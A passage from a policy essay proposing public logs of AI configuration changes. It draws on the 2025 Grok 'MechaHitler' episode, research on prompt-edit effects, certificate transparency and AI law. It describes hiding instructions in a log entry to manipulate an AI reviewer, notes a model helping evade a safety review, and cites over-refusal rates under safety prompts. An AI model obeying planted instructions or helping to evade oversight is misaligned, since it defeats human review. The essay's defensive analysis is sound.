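| 6 | Added lines telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update appended eleven old instructions | No |
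| 8 | Removed the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 12 | Restored that permission in different words | Yes |
| 15 | Removed lines about dry humour and vulgarity, and told Grok not to take its views from Elon Musk, xAI or its own past statements | Yes |

Even the dates of the published edits are uncertain. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) places the first edit on Sunday, while an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said Monday. Neumann and colleagues date the removal to 9 July. A logged start time for each edit would have settled both dates.

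On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. xAI switched it off on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, according to its full statement (xAI, 2025). Observers looked at the published prompts and suspected the weekend's edit. NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from that edit, and Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* said the two new lines had probably contributed. Willison (2026) made the same guess on his weblog on 10 July 2025.

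xAI gave a different explanation late the next day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its account of the code update, which was live for 16 hours. Staff had run *ablations*, in which they remove lines from a prompt to see what each one does, and blamed three of the appended instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Willison then corrected his guess, because the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

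Outsiders could not check xAI's account. The timing supports it, since the worst replies came after the code update rather than right after the published edit. The 12 July edit also supports it, because xAI would have had little reason to restore a permission it thought had caused the episode. But the published lines may still have worsened the effect of the hidden ones.

A reader of the published text could have predicted a political shift, and Fortune reported an apparent rightward tilt on 8 July. The New York Times later measured the shift by applying xAI's old prompts through Grok's API and asking 41 political questions. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. But heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports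 that answers on social issues moved left, which a reader would not have guessed from the text.

The published lines gave no sign that the model would praise Hitler. Even a reader who had all eleven appended instructions might have worried about the one on giving offence, but probably not about the one on sounding human. The result also depended on the model. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a prompt tweak could not make other companies' models behave this way.

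Grok 4, released that week, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, though The Decoder reported that its system prompt did not tell it to. xAI added the 15 July line to stop this.

### How much a small edit changes

Experiments confirm that the size and wording of an edit are poor guides to its effect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI investigator that finds odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures the difference. Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code with parameters named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error. In another case, a system-prompt rule to reply with "NO other text" led a model to invent a file name. Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The investigator also traced a model's willingness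 to help an employee evade a safety review to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Other edits have no measured effect. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants rewrote a model's instructions, and the experimenters compared its output on 20 held-out questions before and after. Four participants working without the study's new tool changed none of the 20 outcomes.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The prompts usually pushed behaviour in the intended direction, but far from completely:

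| Edit | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming two parameters in a user's code | Gemma-3-27B | Errors fell from 26 to 1 in 30 answers |
| Prompts that stress refusing unsafe requests | 13 models | Refusals were 20.8% of answers, against 15.5% under other prompts |
| Prompts that stress asking for clarification | 13 models | Clarifying replies were 47.4%, against 32.3% |
| Participants' own rewrites, without the new tool | The study's test model | 3.25 of 20 outcomes changed on average |

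The kind of instruction may matter more than its length. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal activity of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Persona and format instructions changed this activity deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it, and deeper changes tended to go with larger effects on behaviour. Two real cases are consistent with this, since the word limits that degraded Claude Code in April 2026 concerned format, and two of the three lines xAI blamed were under the heading "Formatting". A monitor who skips such lines to look for political or medical ones could miss the edits that affect behaviour most.

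Writing a prompt doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects either. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people who designed a chatbot and predicted its character misjudged 11 of 15 traits, such as flattery and empathy. The study compared their predictions with activity inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rather than with its replies, so it is only indirect evidence about behaviour.

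### Four mistaken inferences

A verifier cannot conclude from a missing log entry that nothing changed. xAI's prompt files did not include the eleven appended instructions, because code added them after the stage that xAI published. The example provider's log could have the same gap if it recorded the prompt template and another program then added text before the prompt reached the model. The provider's servers should check the complete standing instructions at the last step before the model receives them.

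A stated reason may also be wrong or incomplete. On 9 July 2025, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Two days later xAI blamed old code, and on 12 July Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). All three explanations may be partly true. Later accounts can also attach an explanation to the wrong event. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July episode to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May episode. A reader should treat the reason in an entry as a prediction to test. If the provider says that a new filter catches more overdose advice, the filter should block more of it in tests.

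Nor is a longer safety prompt necessarily a safer one. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague safety instructions with explicit ones that also said what to do in doubtful cases. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, $d'$, from its reluctance to refuse, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests it refuses, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. With the more detailed prompts, average $c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these averages would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of safe ones instead of 4.6%. It would be more cautious but not much better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. There is little evidence for the strongest models, because the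 three frontier models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

The drawback can be much larger. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. Long prompts can still help with other problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Anthropic's long published prompts greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, failures in which Claude applies a trained behaviour in the wrong situation.

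The easiest mistake is to blame an incident on the change that came before it. At the example provider's 200 changes a day, about eight will fall in the hour before any incident, and usually at least one of those will be to a prompt, tool, threshold or version. A change's timing is a reason to test it, but weak evidence that it caused the incident. In the Grok case, a proper test would have compared four configurations: the published lines alone, the appended lines alone, both, and neither.

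### What an entry should carry

The first addition should be test results from running the same questions before and after the change. The provider should log a hash of the question set before running the test, so it can't pick favourable questions afterwards. It should report both scores and counts of what the assistant did, such as refusals, blocked drafts and clarifying questions. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that a prompt can change the evidence a model relies on without improving its final verdicts, so the change could fail to show up in scores alone.

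Scores can also make a newer model look worse than it is. tairc describes a comparison of GPT models from March and June 2023 in which the newer versions' code at first seemed less likely to run, but did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. The entry should therefore state how the provider scored the answers.

A change that passes its tests can still do harm, as Anthropic's word limits did after weeks of testing. Software can compare a model's answers from before and after a change to look for effects that nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which one version of a model kept bringing up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR whatever the subject. A provider could attach a report of such a comparison to each major log entry.

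Entries also need links to the changes they depend on. According to Anthropic, the word limits caused problems "in combination with other prompt changes", and they went live on the same day as a new model. A reader who tested the word limits alone might have found no problem. The example provider's filter entry should likewise link to the entry that set the threshold at 0.80 and note whether anyone had checked that this threshold still suited the new filter.

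The most useful addition is a way to rerun old configurations. The New York Times could test Grok's earlier prompts because xAI had published them and sold access to the model. It could not have reproduced the events of 8 July that way, because the appended instructions weren't in the published files. The provider could keep each configuration available to approved testers for a year, on the attested reference copy that outside testers already need. Testers could then restore the old filter, or remove one sentence from a prompt, and see what changes. They should save any web pages the assistant used in the original conversation, because a later search may return different results.

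Such tests are affordable. Karvonen and colleagues' software ran 5 to 15 experiments per investigation, at a cost of $1 to $2 per investigation. At that price, investigating the example provider's 30 most important changes each day would cost about $11,000 to $22,000 a year, though generating answers from a large commercial model could increase the total.

### Reading 200 entries a day

The entries in a configuration log don't all need the same attention, so software can rank them for readers who won't get through 200 a day. It can put new model versions near the top, because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the choice of model affected the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones far more than the prompt did. Changes that reach all users, concern medicines or elections, or lack test results could come next. The length of an edit should not affect its rank.

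An AI reviewer can also read every entry and compare the old text with the new, but it will miss some problems. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 got past several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug with the help of related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. An AI reviewer should therefore receive the changed line, the linked entries and the full prompt. Because the log is permanent, a monitor can run each new reviewer over old entries to find problems that earlier reviewers missed.

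Suppose four of the 200 daily entries are important, and the AI reviewer flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Staff would receive about 13 entries a day, which would take a little over two hours to read at ten minutes each. The reviewer would still miss about 146 important entries a year. If staff also read ten randomly chosen unflagged entries a day, they would find about eight of the missed entries each year and could estimate how many others the reviewer had missed.

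A provider could try to get an objectionable edit past the reviewer by splitting it into ten harmless-looking ones, so the reviewer should also compare Monday's complete prompt with Friday's. The provider could also hide instructions in the "reason" field that tell an AI reviewer to rank the entry as routine. Willison describes a similar case, in which someone planted instructions in a post on X that made Grok 3 answer a certain phrase with a haiku. The monitor should therefore calculate part of the ranking with fixed rules based on facts that the wording can't influence, such as which component changed and how many users it reaches.

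## Getting providers to log, and acting when they do not

A log helps readers only if the provider adds entries to it. Certificate authorities had little reason of their own to log certificates, and most did so only when browsers began to refuse unlogged ones.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

When the first specification appeared in 2013, the logs held few certificates, mainly from Google and GoDaddy, according to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018). Chrome then raised the pressure in stages, which Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, describe, and Apple followed:

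| Start | Certificates covered | Result if proof of logging was missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Those with extra identity checks | Chrome hid the company name beside the address |
| June 2016 | New ones from Symantec, which had issued bad certificates | Chrome blocked the connection |
| September 2017 | Those of websites that opted in | Chrome blocked the connection |
| July 2018 | All issued after 30 April 2018 | Chrome blocked the connection |
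| Late 2018 | All issued after 15 October 2018 | Apple devices refused the connection |

The last row comes from Spann and Basile (2018), in *Apple Program Updates*. Chrome first planned its general rule for October 2017, but Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, postponed it by six months so that other browsers could join in and log operators could prepare.

Authorities responded more to deadlines than to announcements. Google announced the 2015 rule in September 2013, but most authorities began adding proofs only in the month before it took effect. By February 2018, 63.2% of encrypted connections complied with Chrome's policy. In the week ending 2 September 2018, the rules covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Stark and colleagues credit this partly to the small number of authorities, which could do the work for website owners. A few large companies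 likewise serve most AI users.

Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate authority may issue an unlogged certificate, but Chrome won't accept it. Chrome and Safari together had over 90% of the browser market, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), so few websites would pay for a certificate that both reject.

Refusal gets faults noticed quickly but doesn't explain them. Ayer's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) names 16 authorities whose certificates some or all major browsers rejected, mostly because they had relied on logs that not every browser accepted yet. Five had fixed their systems about a week after Ayer's first warning. An authority must publish an incident report when it breaks an ordinary browser policy, but none of the 16 had broken one. Ayer thinks outsiders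 will probably never learn the causes. A rule for AI providers should therefore require an incident report as well as refusal.

Browsers can also drop a log. If a log has serious or repeated faults, Google Chrome "retires" it and stops accepting any promises the log signs after that moment. Older certificates keep working if they also carry a promise from a log in good standing. An operator that wants to stop can make its log read-only, and Google then publishes the log's final size so that monitors can detect later additions. Apple reserves the right to retire a log at its discretion.

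Someone has to maintain the list of accepted logs. Google Chrome's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* reports that other apps used Chrome's list for their own checks without permission, and that several broke severely when Google updated it. AI customers who want to refuse unlogged configurations should agree on a shared list and pay someone to maintain it.

### Why chatbot users cannot refuse

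Chrome can reject a website's certificate because Google, which makes Chrome, usually doesn't run the website. A chatbot's provider usually writes both the server software and the app, so the app has only the checks the provider chose to add. Developers who use an API write their own software, but that software normally accepts any response the API returns.

Apple's and Meta's apps refuse to connect to servers whose software is not in a log. But each company imposes this check on its own service and could remove it in an app update. Logging every release of the app would let outsiders detect the removal but not prevent it.

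Leaving the decision to individual users would not work well either. In one week of July 2018, Chrome users clicked past 47.8% of warnings about missing proof of logging, compared with 28.0% of all bypassable certificate warnings. In 19% of the help-forum threads that Stark and colleagues reviewed, people said the blocked websites worked in other browsers. Someone who urgently wants to know a safe dose would probably dismiss a warning about a missing log entry too.

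The first browser maker to enforce a new rule risks losing users to rivals. The first AI provider to log its changes would face a similar risk, because journalists could read about its mistakes while its competitors' stayed hidden. Pressure to log has to come from organisations that can make the same demand of several providers.

### Who else could refuse

| Who | Power | Cost of refusing | Precedent |
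|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and app stores | Block an app or its connections | Angry phone owners, and suspicion of favouring their own AI | Apple's rule for certificates |
| Cloud marketplaces and API gateways | Remove a model from sale or rank it lower | Lost sales, as developers can go to the provider directly | Cloudflare's logging of certificates |
| Large companies and governments | Withhold a contract or reject answers | Keeping a second provider ready | Contracts that require notice of changes |
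| Insurers | Raise premiums or exclude claims | Lost customers | Questions about security controls in cyber insurance |
| Courts | Order disclosure and draw conclusions from missing records | Years of litigation | Rules on destroyed evidence |
| Regulators | Fine a provider or bar it from a market | Public money, and political resistance | New York's registration of AI developers |

Large customers are the best place to start, because they write their own software and can reject answers automatically. The hospital group's contract could require the example provider to log every change. The group's software could then copy Chrome's stages, first recording answers that lack a valid receipt, then alerting staff, and after six months sending those questions to another provider. This would protect the group's patients, but other users would benefit only if the contract also covered the public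 services. A government department has more reason to insist on that, since it buys on behalf of the public.

A gateway could make the same demand on behalf of thousands of small developers. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served, although no browser required this for most of them. In early 2018, it accounted for about 42% of the complying websites among the 10,000 most popular. A gateway such as OpenRouter could rank models with valid receipts above the rest. Dropping a popular model would be harder, and cloud companies that have invested in an AI provider may not want to drop that provider's models.

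Of the parties that could enforce logging, the operating system is most like a browser. Apple's certificate rule already applies to apps as well as Safari, and Apple warns that an app may be unable to connect to its servers if their certificates break the rule. A phone could have a built-in check of AI receipts that app makers could not alter. But Apple and Google have their own AI services, so an independent body should write the check, and those services should have to pass it too.

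Insurers and courts are weaker substitutes. Insurers have little claims history for pricing the risk of unlogged changes. Courts usually act after someone has been harmed, but providers have a reason to keep good records because courts may draw inferences from missing ones. US federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A provider could also use a witnessed log to defend itself against a false accusation.

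### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York require a public log of configuration changes, but they do impose narrower duties to keep records or report changes.

The AI Act's strictest record-keeping duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The example provider's general assistant is not in that category, but its schools version would be if the provider intended it to grade pupils. Four duties matter here:

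- **Event records (Articles 12 and 19).** The system must automatically record events relevant to risks and substantial modifications, and the provider must keep the records under its control for at least six months.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** The provider must keep it up to date, including a description of relevant changes over the system's life.
- **Substantial modification (Article 3).** This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
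- **New assessment (Article 43).** A substantial modification requires one. Routine prompt edits that the provider planned for in the original assessment generally do not.

Authorities can demand these records, but the public has no right to them. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and grading, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

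The same law bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has taken adequate precautions against such use. It lists prompt design, run-time guardrails and content filters among the possible precautions. A provider that loosens one of these settings could therefore break the law, but it has no duty to make the change public.

Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate duties. They must keep technical documentation up to date and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance. Signatories promise to update a model's documentation when the model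 changes and to keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. These records are the closest EU practice comes to a history of changes, but they cover models rather than each prompt or threshold, and the provider stores them privately.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. When they release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must publish a report giving its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is substantial, and explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. A one-line prompt edit would probably not count as a substantial modification, so the law would not have covered the Grok edit of May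 2025.

The California law also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years. A salted commitment beside each redaction would strengthen this rule, because an investigator could later check that the text the developer hands over is the original.

The reporting duties in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), are almost the same but take effect only on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't cover companies that only deploy or build on other developers' models. Such a company would have nothing to report under the Act even if it rewrote its chatbot's instructions every day.

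New York goes further than California by barring large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially. It covers only ownership, addresses and contacts, but legislators could add the address and public key of a configuration log. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, about 0.005 cents per request for the example provider, so a fine for unlogged changes would have to be much higher.

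On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Responding to late entries, missing entries and split views

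A regulator or a group of large customers could use a scale like this one for the example provider:

| Breach | Evidence needed | Provider's right to answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late entry | The entry's start time, and witness timestamps showing that it entered the log after the deadline | Three working days | Public incident report, then fines if lateness recurs |
| Missing entry | A signed receipt for a configuration that no log contains, or server records | A week, or a day if answers are dangerous | Publication of the missing entry, notice to users, a fine and an outside audit |
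| Split view | Two signed tree heads of the same size with different roots | A hearing on fines after the log's suspension | Immediate suspension of the log, and a new log under another operator |

A late entry is usually easy to prove, since the provider signed the start time. If the provider wrote a false time to appear punctual, users' earlier receipts could show that the time was false. The incident report should name the cause and the number of requests affected. An outage of both logs would be a reasonable excuse for a late entry if the provider followed its emergency procedure.

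A missing entry is harder to prove. Repeated alarms from outside tests justify an inquiry but not a fine, because they show only that the answers changed. The regulator should have the power to demand server records, and the provider should see the tests before it replies. If the records show that servers ran unlogged settings while receipts listed logged ones, the regulator should investigate whether the provider did it deliberately, because a routing fault can produce the same mismatch.

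The two conflicting heads in a split view are enough evidence against the log for customers to stop accepting its new entries before anyone finds the cause. The provider may still have a defence against a fine, for example that someone stole its signing key. The assistant can keep running while the log is suspended, because its servers can keep their current settings and submit changes to the backup log, just as websites stay up when Chrome retires a log.

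The fines must also leave the provider better off confessing than hiding. Let $L$ be the fine for a late entry, $M$ the fine for a missing one and $q$ the chance that someone discovers the omission. A provider that has missed a deadline saves money by logging the change late only if

$$L < qM$$

If $L$ is $10,000 and $q$ is 10%, $M$ must be more than $100,000. The same reasoning supports a small fine, or none, when a provider reports its own first late entry.

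### The case against a mandate

Running a log is cheap, but adapting a company's servers to refuse unlogged settings is expensive. If this takes three engineers two months, it uses 5% of a year's labour at a ten-person company and 0.05% at a thousand-person company. A universal mandate would therefore favour the largest providers, which the public may have most reason to watch.

The usual remedy is an exemption for small companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, and the EU's amending law simplifies documentation for smaller firms, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The threshold for requiring a configuration log should be the number of users, perhaps a million a month. Training compute would be a poor threshold because a company can reach millions of people with a model that someone else trained.

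Opponents can also argue that a log helps attackers. Escrow and delayed publication protect a filter's contents, but an attacker can still infer from the time of an emergency fix that something was wrong. Website owners similarly objected that certificate logs would expose secret domain names. Google Chrome decided against allowing the names to be hidden, because no proposal balanced the owners' needs with users' security. One certificate authority offered to strip names from logged certificates anyway, and large public websites selected the option by accident. The option produced invalid proofs, which caused the errors at eight of the ten websites with the most failures in one week of July 2018.

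Chrome's approach would be too strict for filter thresholds, so the public has to rely on escrow reviewers for some of the most important settings. The web's experience is still a reason to offer few secrecy options and to test each one.

The most serious objection is that a mandate could make providers' behaviour harder to follow. If each entry takes time to write, engineers will combine ten edits into one entry, and readers won't be able to tell which edit changed the assistant's answers. Software that fills in most of the entry removes much of the reason to combine edits, and the admission rules can require a separate entry for each purpose. Neither measure stops a provider from moving an instruction out of the prompt. If it wants the assistant to favour a partner's painkiller, it can train that preference into the model. The log would then contain a new hash of the weights, from which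 readers can learn far less than from a sentence in a prompt.

Training a preference into a model takes longer than editing text and can have side effects, so it suits a lasting commercial preference better than a quick political edit. A regulator can require test results for every new set of weights and let escrow reviewers inspect the training instructions. Those measures would expose some hidden preferences, but a provider could train in one that nobody thought to test for.

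A mandate could also come too early. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the standards were late, and configuration entries have no agreed standard. Governments could begin by requiring logs in their own AI contracts, where they can correct a bad format at the next renewal. Providers with the most to hide are the least likely to log voluntarily, so a law for services with more than a million users would be reasonable once several providers have used a common format for a year or so.
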